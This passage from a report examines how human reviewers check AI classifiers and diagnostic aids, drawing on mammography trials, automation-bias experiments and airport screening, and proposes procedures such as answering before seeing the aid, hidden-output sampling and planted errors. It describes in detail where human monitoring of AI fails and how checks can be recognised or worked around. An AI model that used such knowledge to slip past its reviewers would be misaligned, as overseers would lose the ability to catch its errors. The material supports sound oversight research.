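A model update can then make everything she has learned about the classifier out of date. The new version might handle the old insult correctly but misread sarcasm. We can only infer that this weakens checking, but there is some evidence that people are slow to react to a change. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Some saw only correct suggestions in the first three tables and others saw only wrong ones, but this made no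 meaningful difference to their performance. Manzey's students, by contrast, became much more careful after seeing one early failure. The people checking figures may not have noticed the early errors, in which case they couldn't have learned from them.

Software updates also limit what a trial can prove. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that installs a later version can't assume its radiologists will catch the same share of the program's errors.

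### Explanations that persuade

A gauge shows a number, but a language model can also give reasons for its answer in confident prose. This seems likely to make independent judgement harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

An aid can mislead people without a persuasive explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more errors than a control group who didn't, whether it came as a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. With only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and volunteers on about 76%. Adding a good explanation to a wrong label may mislead people even more.

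People can also treat an answer differently when they believe it came from an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

Doing more research doesn't necessarily improve a reviewer's judgement, because people who search for support for a claim can usually find some. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026), participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

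PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports a higher rate of deference in a study where people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. Those who opened it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time and its correct ones more than 90% of the time. These figures probably overstate how often reviewers in general would defer, because people are more likely to ask for help with puzzles they cannot solve.

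### Queues that contain only flagged items

Many organisations send reviewers only the items that the classifier has flagged. This difference has the clearest effect of those described here, and the effect follows from arithmetic without any assumption about psychology.

Take 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. The reviewer therefore receives 585 items:

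| Group | Items | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged and sent to review | 585 | 90 | 15.4% |
| Cleared without review | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

However careful the reviewer is, she can't catch the harmful items the classifier misses, because she never sees them. She can still do useful work by clearing the 495 harmless items it flagged. But if she wrongly clears one in ten of the 90 harmful items it flagged, the number of harmful items that get through rises from 10 to 19. In this arrangement, human review protects people from wrongful removal, but it isn't a second check on safety because it can only reduce protection from harmful content.

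Checking a small sample of the cleared items would not tell the organisation much. A random 1% sample contains about 94 items, and a reviewer would have to read the samples from about ten such batches, or some 940 items, to find one missed item on average. Organisations may therefore need larger samples or seeded errors.

The queue may also change how the reviewer judges. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting scans by risk can give a radiologist a list with an unusually high proportion of cancers, which may subconsciously shift her threshold for recalling a patient. In the example, about one in six or seven flagged items is harmful, compared with one in 100 overall. A reviewer who gets used to the higher rate might remove more borderline posts than she did when she saw everything.

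Some systems instead send people the items the model is least confident about. This directs attention to likely errors, but people may not be able to correct them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items, of which the model got 76 wrong. Showing participants the model's top two answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. Seeing the model's output led them to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

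### What breast-screening studies have measured

Radiologists provide some of the best evidence on AI review, because they are trained professionals and researchers can establish which patients had cancer. The most cited experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

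| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. The gap in each row therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

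A study published in July 2026 filled that gap on a small scale. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with it.

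The readers moved their eyes over these images about 6% less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, while their detection rate fell by nearly half. This suggests the AI changed how readers interpreted the images more than how much they looked, although an average over the whole image can't show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

In this set of cases, the AI marked 26 of the 40 cancers and 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. An unmarked image was thus no evidence that the patient was healthy, and a reader who found it reassuring gave the AI too much weight. The readers couldn't have known that, and may have relied on the AI as they would in ordinary screening, where an unmarked image is better evidence of health. They also correctly judged more of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked, 39% compared with 21% without AI. So they appear to have recalled fewer patients both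 when the AI missed a cancer and when it marked a normal mammogram. Everyone read without AI first, so part of the fall in detection could reflect a general change between the two sessions.

Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against cancers the AI misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weakened blood vessels in brain scans. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings of each kind, so the result is tentative. An expert can examine the place a false alarm marks and reject the finding, but the AI doesn't prompt readers to look for a cancer it has missed.

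The MASAI trial tested AI in actual screening. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read scans scored 10. Every scan was therefore still read by a person, unlike the cleared items in the example above. Women in the control group had the standard two readings without AI.

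*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
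| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim. It did not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval for their ratio ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening with AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

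The improvement in the second row needs careful interpretation. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found later without AI, and some perhaps never.

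MASAI is strong evidence that a person and an AI can work well together, but it compares whole screening arrangements and does not separately measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. The trial is compatible with the Nottingham result because radiologists, like the X-ray reviewer who gave her aid the correct weight, can catch fewer of an AI's misses and still do better overall.

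### Reviewers with other work to do

The tasks in these studies resemble an AI reviewer's work much more than the simulated cockpits did, but the studies don't test the effect of secondary duties. The programmers in Dissanayake's study had one task at a time, and the trial of AI screening did not compare radiologists who had other work with radiologists who only read scans.

The omission matters because employers are likely to find other uses for the time AI saves. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That may well benefit patients, but the trial's results may not apply to a hospital that interrupts screening sessions with other work.

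Recent experiments have tested related kinds of pressure. Cao (2026), in *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, registered a trial with about 600 people that varies how hard each problem is and whether the AI's recommendation is correct. But a harder problem demands more attention to the item, whereas a second duty takes attention away from it. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis on risky decisions, used time limits and found no significant effect on how often people took advice. Researchers have also had people memorise a string of digits while choosing between answers attributed to an AI and to a human expert. This adds a concurrent task, but it measures whose advice people prefer, not whether they catch mistakes.

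People who supervise AI agents already divide their attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, a tool designed for the short waits while an agent works, and its data suggested that people using it spent less time away from the agent's tab. Participants worked on a single task, but four of them said they ran several agents at once. Staying on the right tab helps only if people also notice problems there, which Dissanayake's confident programmers often failed to do.

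There is better evidence that small amounts of extra work affect reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. If typing one number discourages people from overruling an AI, a queue of unanswered calls could plausibly have a larger effect, though this is an inference.

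### When overruling makes things worse

Like the crew of the Vincennes, a reviewer can override a system that is right. Where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, this may happen often enough to cancel out the benefit of having her there. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes *corrective overriding* (rejecting wrong advice) from *detrimental overriding* (rejecting correct advice). Accuracy depends on the balance between them.

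Suppose the AI is wrong on a share *e* of items. The reviewer overrules a share *h* of its errors, which is her catch rate, and a share *f* of its correct answers. If each item has only two possible answers, then

change in accuracy = e × h − (1 − e) × f

For a reviewer who catches 80% of the AI's errors, the break-even points are:

| AI's error rate | She lowers accuracy if she wrongly overrules more than |
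|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 5 correct answers |
| 5% | 1 in 24 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,250 |

Even an excellent reviewer can make a very accurate classifier's results worse, because few people can examine 1,250 correct answers and wrongly reject only one.

Large reviews support this concern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons of human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. According to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they found that the benefit of teaming depended on the person's ability, the AI's ability and the type of task. *AutoAnalysis* is a meta-analysis that updates automatically with new studies, and its latest run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. In that run, teams did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by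 about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35).

That second comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the person and the AI turned out to be better, and an organisation may not know in advance which that will be. An automated system also selects the studies, and its mistakes could affect the result. Still, there is now too much evidence to assume that adding a reviewer to a good classifier improves its decisions.

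People may also underuse good aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a signal-detection experiment with 127 participants, starts from the observation that people with diagnostic aids usually perform below the best possible level because they tend to underuse them. As its title states, people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Underuse and excessive deference can occur in the same reviewer, who may reject good advice when she feels sure and accept bad advice when she does not.

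The argument against overruling the classifier is weaker when some mistakes matter more than others. A reviewer who sees all 10,000 items, catches 8 of the classifier's 10 misses and wrongly removes 50 harmless posts adds 42 errors overall. Her work is still worthwhile if leaving a harmful post up is more than 6.25 times (50 ÷ 8) as bad as removing a harmless one. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a threat of violence, but they might not for a rude joke.

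Reviewers may have their own views about which errors matter. One grader in the workshops looked for marks that were too generous and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for marks that were too harsh, reasoning that extra points did no harm. If every reviewer took the second approach, the class's grades would end up inflated even if each correction was right.

An organisation could also decide that checking costs more than it is worth. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Gérard Cachon argues that as AI improves, employers must pay more to motivate careful inspection. If a proper check takes £1 worth of effort and one item in 1,000 is wrong, an employee would need a reward of more than £1,000 for each error found to make checking worthwhile. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, one choice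 a rational manager might make is to rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. This is an economic argument, not a measurement of how reviewers behave. It is most convincing where failures do little harm and can be reversed, and where the manager who accepts them also bears the consequences.

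## Review procedures that keep a separate human judgement

An organisation that wants a separate human judgement can collect a reviewer's answer before showing her the aid's, hide the aid's output in some cases, or plant errors and see whether she catches them. Each procedure records what the reviewer concludes for herself, which ordinary review logs do not. Most of the research behind these procedures, however, involved people who had no other duties.

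### Judging before seeing the aid's answer

The reviewer opens a case with the aid's output hidden and records a decision that she cannot erase. The software then shows the aid's answer, she keeps or changes her decision, and the system stores both the first and final decisions. Radiologists call this *second-reader* mode, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* reports that many approved AI products use it. In *concurrent* mode, the AI's results appear while the radiologist reads the image.

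The procedure targets automation bias, because the aid's verdict can't affect a reading the reviewer has already finished. It should also reduce complacency, since she has to enter an answer for every case. The stored decisions can also be used to calculate two measures that Raees and Papangelis describe. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of correct first answers a person keeps when the advice is wrong, and *relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers a person corrects when the advice is right. If a reviewer starts out right on 10 of the aid's errors and changes her mind on 4, her relative self-reliance is 60%.

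Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such procedures in an online experiment. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In some conditions, its suggestion and reasons appeared immediately. In others, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*.

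| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once scored 41 percentage points lower than people without AI, and the forcing designs reduced that gap by 19 points. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so recording a first answer may have helped no more than a 30-second delay. People who answered first could also still defer to the AI. If they were initially as accurate as people without AI and finished at the forcing designs' average of 27%, they gave up nearly half of their correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

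Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better on the cases it got wrong. An organisation that lets reviewers choose the procedure they find most comfortable may therefore end up with a less effective one.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage in judging first. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave correct advice on two cases and wrong advice on the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. Those who judged first had not yet seen any advice on that case, so the result mainly shows that wrong advice does harm, and is weaker evidence of how well people keep to a recorded answer after seeing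 advice.

### Whether people cling to their first answer

The results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results with each X-ray, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

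On findings about which radiologists usually agree, participants who diagnosed first were right in 66% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 62% for the others. With so few participants, that difference could easily be chance. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first, 91% for the others, and 94% for the AI alone.

The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's answers later changed only 70 of their own 10,560, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Many of the other answers that disagreed with the AI were probably wrong. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. Because the questions were yes-or-no, exactly one answer was right in each disagreement, so the 11% must have consisted of about 7.5% on which the AI was right and 3.5% on which the radiologists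 were. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, as judged by the majority verdict of a panel whose members often disagreed.

Committing to an answer first can therefore make a reviewer less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed another experiment and reached the compatible conclusion that deciding first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without necessarily helping them tell which advice to reject.

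Doctors in a randomised trial were more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of the chatbot GPT-4. Some doctors answered before consulting the AI, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI's written commentary on where it and the doctor disagreed may have been more persuasive than the percentages and flags that the radiologists saw.

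Doctors who answered first scored 82% overall, and those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's view first did about 9 percentage points better. Everett and colleagues scored the quality of the answers, not how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes, so the trial cannot show which order protects better against those mistakes.

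In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its analysis appeared to follow the doctor's. Other organisations could repeat this fault, so the software should withhold the reviewer's answer from the aid until it has produced its own.

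### The cost in time, and the effect of hurry

Studies differ on whether reviewers take longer when they answer before the AI does. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. The doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

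Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung scans and estimated that second-reader mode adds 78 seconds to an unaided reading, while concurrent mode saves 11 seconds. Both estimates are so imprecise that either mode could lengthen or shorten the reading. If the 78-second estimate is right, 60 scans would take an extra 78 minutes, which a reviewer with other duties may not have.

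Answering before seeing the AI's advice may help most when people are under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. In an experiment with 316 participants, people under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when it appeared before they had answered, but people without time pressure did not show this difference. In an earlier experiment with 159 participants, people who had worked under time pressure behaved in much the same way after the researchers removed it. If this also happens at work, reviewers could carry habits from busy periods into quieter ones.

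*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in an image before and after they saw an AI's estimate. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they moved further under time stress.

The procedure fails if reviewers treat the first answer as a formality. A moderator with calls waiting can enter "harmless" for every post, knowing that she can correct it after seeing the classifier's result. The organisation therefore has to score first answers as well as final ones. It also has to decide what to do when a reviewer abandons her first answer. The X-ray reviewer caught 84% of threats when working alone, but only 46% of the threats the aid missed after she saw its "all clear", so she would still abandon many correct first answers. One option is to search any bag she first wanted to stop, even if she later changes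 her mind.

### Hiding the aid's output on some cases

A reviewer can judge a case before seeing the aid's output only if she receives the case, and in many organisations she never receives those the classifier has cleared. To cover them, the organisation can draw a random sample from all cases and mix it into her queue with the aid's output removed. She decides each case, and the software compares her answer with the aid's before anyone acts on the case. A colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the aid then settles any disagreement.

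The reviewer's results on these cases show how well she judges without the classifier, and can reveal a loss of skill that good joint results with the classifier would hide. The harmful items she finds among those the classifier cleared help estimate what it misses, which a queue of only flagged items would not show. Regular unaided cases may also keep her in practice.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a statistical method for evaluating the decisions of a person alone, an AI alone and a person with AI. The method works if an organisation randomises whether the decision maker sees the AI's recommendation, and if the recommendation can affect the outcome only through that person's decision. The paper applies it to a risk score that US judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the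 judges' decisions, whether or not the judges had seen the score.

An unaided reading can catch cancers that radiologists miss when they use AI. In the Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. They also correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, and their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

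Only the earlier reading could identify those 39 cancers. Some answers would have changed anyway, because radiologists do not always reach the same conclusion twice. The unaided reading also always came first, a problem an organisation could reduce by varying the order.

Hidden-output review can also help estimate how many harmful items both the aid and the reviewer missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. Similarly, if the aid finds *A* harmful items, the reviewer separately finds *R*, and *B* items are on both lists, then

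estimated total = A × R / B

Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 items without the aid's output and finds 80 harmful ones, while the aid finds 90. If 72 are on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together they found 98, so about 2 remain.

The formula assumes that the two checks err independently. If 78 items are on both lists, the estimate drops to about 92, the number the checks have found between them. The organisation would conclude that almost nothing remained, even if both checks had missed the same 8 of 100 harmful items.

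The main drawback is the amount of reading, since about 940 cleared items in the earlier example contain only one miss. The organisation can sample more heavily where it expects mistakes, such as among items that the classifier nearly flagged. If it reads half of those and 2% of the rest, each miss found in the first group counts as 2 in the estimate and each one found in the second counts as 50, so the estimate depends heavily on a few finds in the second group.

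The reviewer may also realize from a missing verdict that she is reading a sample case. If she tries harder on it, her baseline will be too high and the aid will seem more harmful than it is. If she had to judge every case before seeing the aid's answer, all cases would look the same until she had decided.

Withholding the aid in some cases can affect how people use it in others. Swaroop and colleagues compared people who always saw AI advice before making their own decision with people whose AI help varied in form and was sometimes absent. When the advice came first and there was no time pressure, the second group followed wrong advice more often. The study found no significant difference under time pressure.

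### A proposal for a submarine crew

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose review sampling for someone who has other duties, such as a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. The technician would also monitor security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices, and an AI would investigate each alert and write out its reasoning.

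The system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as the submarine's depth, the number of vessels it is tracking and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. For example, tracking more than 15 vessels would count as a high workload. When the workload was high, the AI would handle more of the low-value alerts without showing them to the technician.

Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could train the technician to approve whatever the AI produces, so they propose logging every alert the AI handles alone for later audit and periodically forcing a sample back to human review. They describe their central claim, that data about the vessel's situation predict how well a person reviews, as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and they have not tested the sampling either.

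Forced review would give an unaided baseline only if the system also hid the AI's conclusion and reasoning, which the proposal does not specify. Sampling on quiet watches would disrupt the crew least, but it would only measure how well the technician reviews when there is time. It is more important to know how well the technician reviews on busy watches, but sampling then would take attention from a vessel that might be about to collide with something.

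### Planting errors with known answers

To seed an error, the organisation takes a case whose correct answer it knows, attaches a wrong verdict from the aid and places it in the queue. The software records the reviewer's decision, stops the case before anyone acts on it and shows her the correct answer. This directly measures how often she catches the aid's errors, regardless of whether she misses them because she does not look or because she defers to the aid. Seeing the aid fail may also make her check more, as Manzey's students did after a single failure.

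Airports have long used a related technique called *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use it to improve detection because real threats are so rare. Many countries require it, and it also helps identify officers who detect too few threats. Projection alone tests detection in general, so to test whether officers judge independently of an automated aid, an airport would have to show the planted threat with a false "all clear" from the aid.

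People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when they are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a cancer rate of only three or four per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

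*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, decide more quickly that an image is safe, and become less willing to report a target. A reviewer looking for a classifier's errors is likely to do the same when those errors are rare.

The evidence is mixed on whether planting errors helps reviewers detect errors by making them more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to counter the rarity effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets interrupted ordinary work with bursts of cases in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*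 found that inserting cases with known targets did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image.

The Swedish study suggests how large the side effects of planting errors could be. When half the women had cancer, its radiologists, reading without AI, found 81% of cancers and correctly cleared 67% of healthy women. The hospital's original readers, who had seen the same mammograms in ordinary screening, found 61% and cleared 98%. Few organisations would plant errors so heavily, but they still need to record false alarms alongside the catch rate, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted threat. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* includes both catches and false alarms in the possible outcomes of a screening decision.

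### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose that an organisation wants to know whether a reviewer's catch rate has fallen from *p₁* to *p₂* since she took on other duties. If *p̄* is the average of the two rates, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of reporting a change when there has been none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% requires about 81 planted errors before the change and 81 after it.

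| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors in each period | Shifts needed at two per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 293 | 147 |
| 80% to 60% | 81 | 41 |
| 80% to 40% | 22 | 11 |

Detecting a fall to 60% would take about eight weeks in each period for a reviewer who works five shifts a week. A manager who plants 10 errors a month and sees the number caught drop from 8 to 6 has learned almost nothing about whether the reviewer's performance has changed. Natural errors would take far longer to accumulate, and someone would have to find them another way.

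Several reviewers can share the test, but the result then applies only to the team as a whole. Ten people could reach the total if each reviewed about eight errors, but that would be too few to show which of them had stopped checking.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had airport screeners rate a representative sample of projected images, and 24% showed visible artefacts. Suppose a reviewer catches every planted error that has an artefact, and catches the others at the same rate as real errors. If that rate fell from 80% to 60%, her measured rate would fall only from about 85% to 70%, and detecting the fall would take about 118 planted errors in each period instead of 81.

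Even a planted error that looks authentic may be easier to catch than the aid's real mistakes. A gun has a familiar shape, while a classifier may fail on a new insult that nobody on the staff understands. The organisation could plant the aid's own past errors instead, using hidden-output review as one way to collect them. But it could collect only errors that somebody had noticed, so the measured catch rate would probably still be too high. A model update could also correct the collected errors and introduce others.

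Planting errors in live work carries some danger too. If the software fails to remove a planted case, a threatening post could stay online or a false bomb alert could close a checkpoint. Each planted case also takes time the reviewer could have spent on a real one.

### Why override counts are a poor substitute

Counting how often reviewers overrule the aid takes less work, because it needs no extra cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a report showing that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners the system rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

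The officials may well be rubber-stamping the ratings, but the two figures cannot prove it. A high-risk rating does not mean a prisoner is certain to reoffend, so the other 82% were not all mistakes. The figures also do not show whether the 3.2% that the officials changed were the ones that most needed changing.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a more systematic scheme for chest X-rays. To look for automation bias, the scheme measured agreement between readers and AI at 10 points over three months, with 18 images for each reader at each point. The sample size was calculated to detect a medium-sized change in agreement, but even a large change in the share of AI errors that readers catch may barely affect agreement. If the AI is wrong on 5% of images, 18 images contain about one error. A reader who went from catching 80% of errors to catching 20% would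 agree with the AI on only about half an image more in each set of 18. Agreement could also rise because the AI had improved or the reader had learned from it.

If overrides change suddenly, hidden-output cases or planted errors could help establish whether the reviewer has stopped checking.

### Reviewers with other duties

None of the studies of answering first, hidden output or planted errors described here compared reviewers with and without a second job. The closest result for unaided work comes from the hand-back experiment, in which people who were also steering and managing fuel monitored better after ten minutes without the automation. Time pressure resembles a long queue more than a second job, since a hurried reader is still looking at the case. Threat image projection is in everyday use, but that alone does not show how other duties affect a screener. Conklin's submarine technician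 has many other duties, but the procedure is only a proposal.

Answering before seeing the aid's output is probably the hardest procedure to maintain in a busy post, because it takes effort on every case when reviewers have the least to spare. Planted errors add only a few cases per shift, so an organisation could use them to test whether answering first still works when reviewers are busy.

A direct test of whether other duties weaken independent judgement has four conditions, so it needs many more cases than a before-and-after comparison. Suppose other duties lower the catch rate by 20 percentage points more when the aid's output is visible than when it is hidden. With catch rates between 20% and 80%, detecting that difference with the same power would take roughly 160 known cases in each condition, or about 630 in all. At two cases per shift, one reviewer would need more than 300 shifts.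 Ten reviewers could finish in six or seven weeks if their results were similar enough to combine.

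## Staffing, second reviewers and legal duties

Every procedure for keeping a reviewer's judgement independent takes some of her time, and an organisation can calculate how much time she has. In the earlier example, a classifier sent 585 of 10,000 items for review. If one person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift without a break, she has about 49 seconds for each. If other duties take half the shift, she has about 25 seconds.

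### How much other work a reviewer can take on

Whether 25 seconds is enough depends on the decision. For example, confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

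To find the time a competent review needs, an organisation can give its reviewers cases with known answers and no other duties, and measure how long they take to reach the accuracy it requires. If *n* items arrive in a shift of *H* hours and each needs *t* hours of review, the largest share of the shift that other duties can take is

d = 1 − nt/H

| Time a review needs | Review time for 585 items | Most that other duties can take |
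|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.3 hours | 59% of the shift |
| 30 seconds | 4.9 hours | 39% |
| 40 seconds | 6.5 hours | 19% |
| 60 seconds | 9.8 hours | None, and one reviewer is too few |

Breaks also have to fit into the last column, and an organisation that fills the rest with other work will probably run into trouble, because items rarely arrive at an even pace. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable review times, gives the average wait before a review starts as

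wait = t × u/(1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. With 40-second reviews and no other duties, items wait about 3 minutes. If phone calls take 15% of her time, which is within the 19% limit, each review in effect takes 47 seconds and the average wait rises to about 17 minutes. A reviewer who sees the queue growing may respond by reading less of each item. Her output would then look normal, and only a measure of her catch rate on the aid's errors would reveal the change.

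### Protected time and rotation

A reviewer with four hours of other work can do her reviews in protected blocks, while somebody else takes the calls, or between calls. Either schedule allows 25 seconds per item, but psychologists have repeatedly found that people are slower and make more mistakes just after switching tasks. Suppose she returns to the queue 80 times in a shift and needs 20 seconds each time to pick up where she left off. She loses 27 minutes, which cuts her time per item from 25 seconds to 22.

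Those three seconds probably matter less than which task she neglects when both need her. Neglecting a caller on hold has visible results, as neglecting the manual tasks did in the Task Battery experiments, but neglecting a post that the classifier has already labelled has none. Protected time keeps the two tasks from competing for her attention. The evidence for protected time is indirect, because those experiments compared having other tasks with having none and did not test different ways of arranging the same work.

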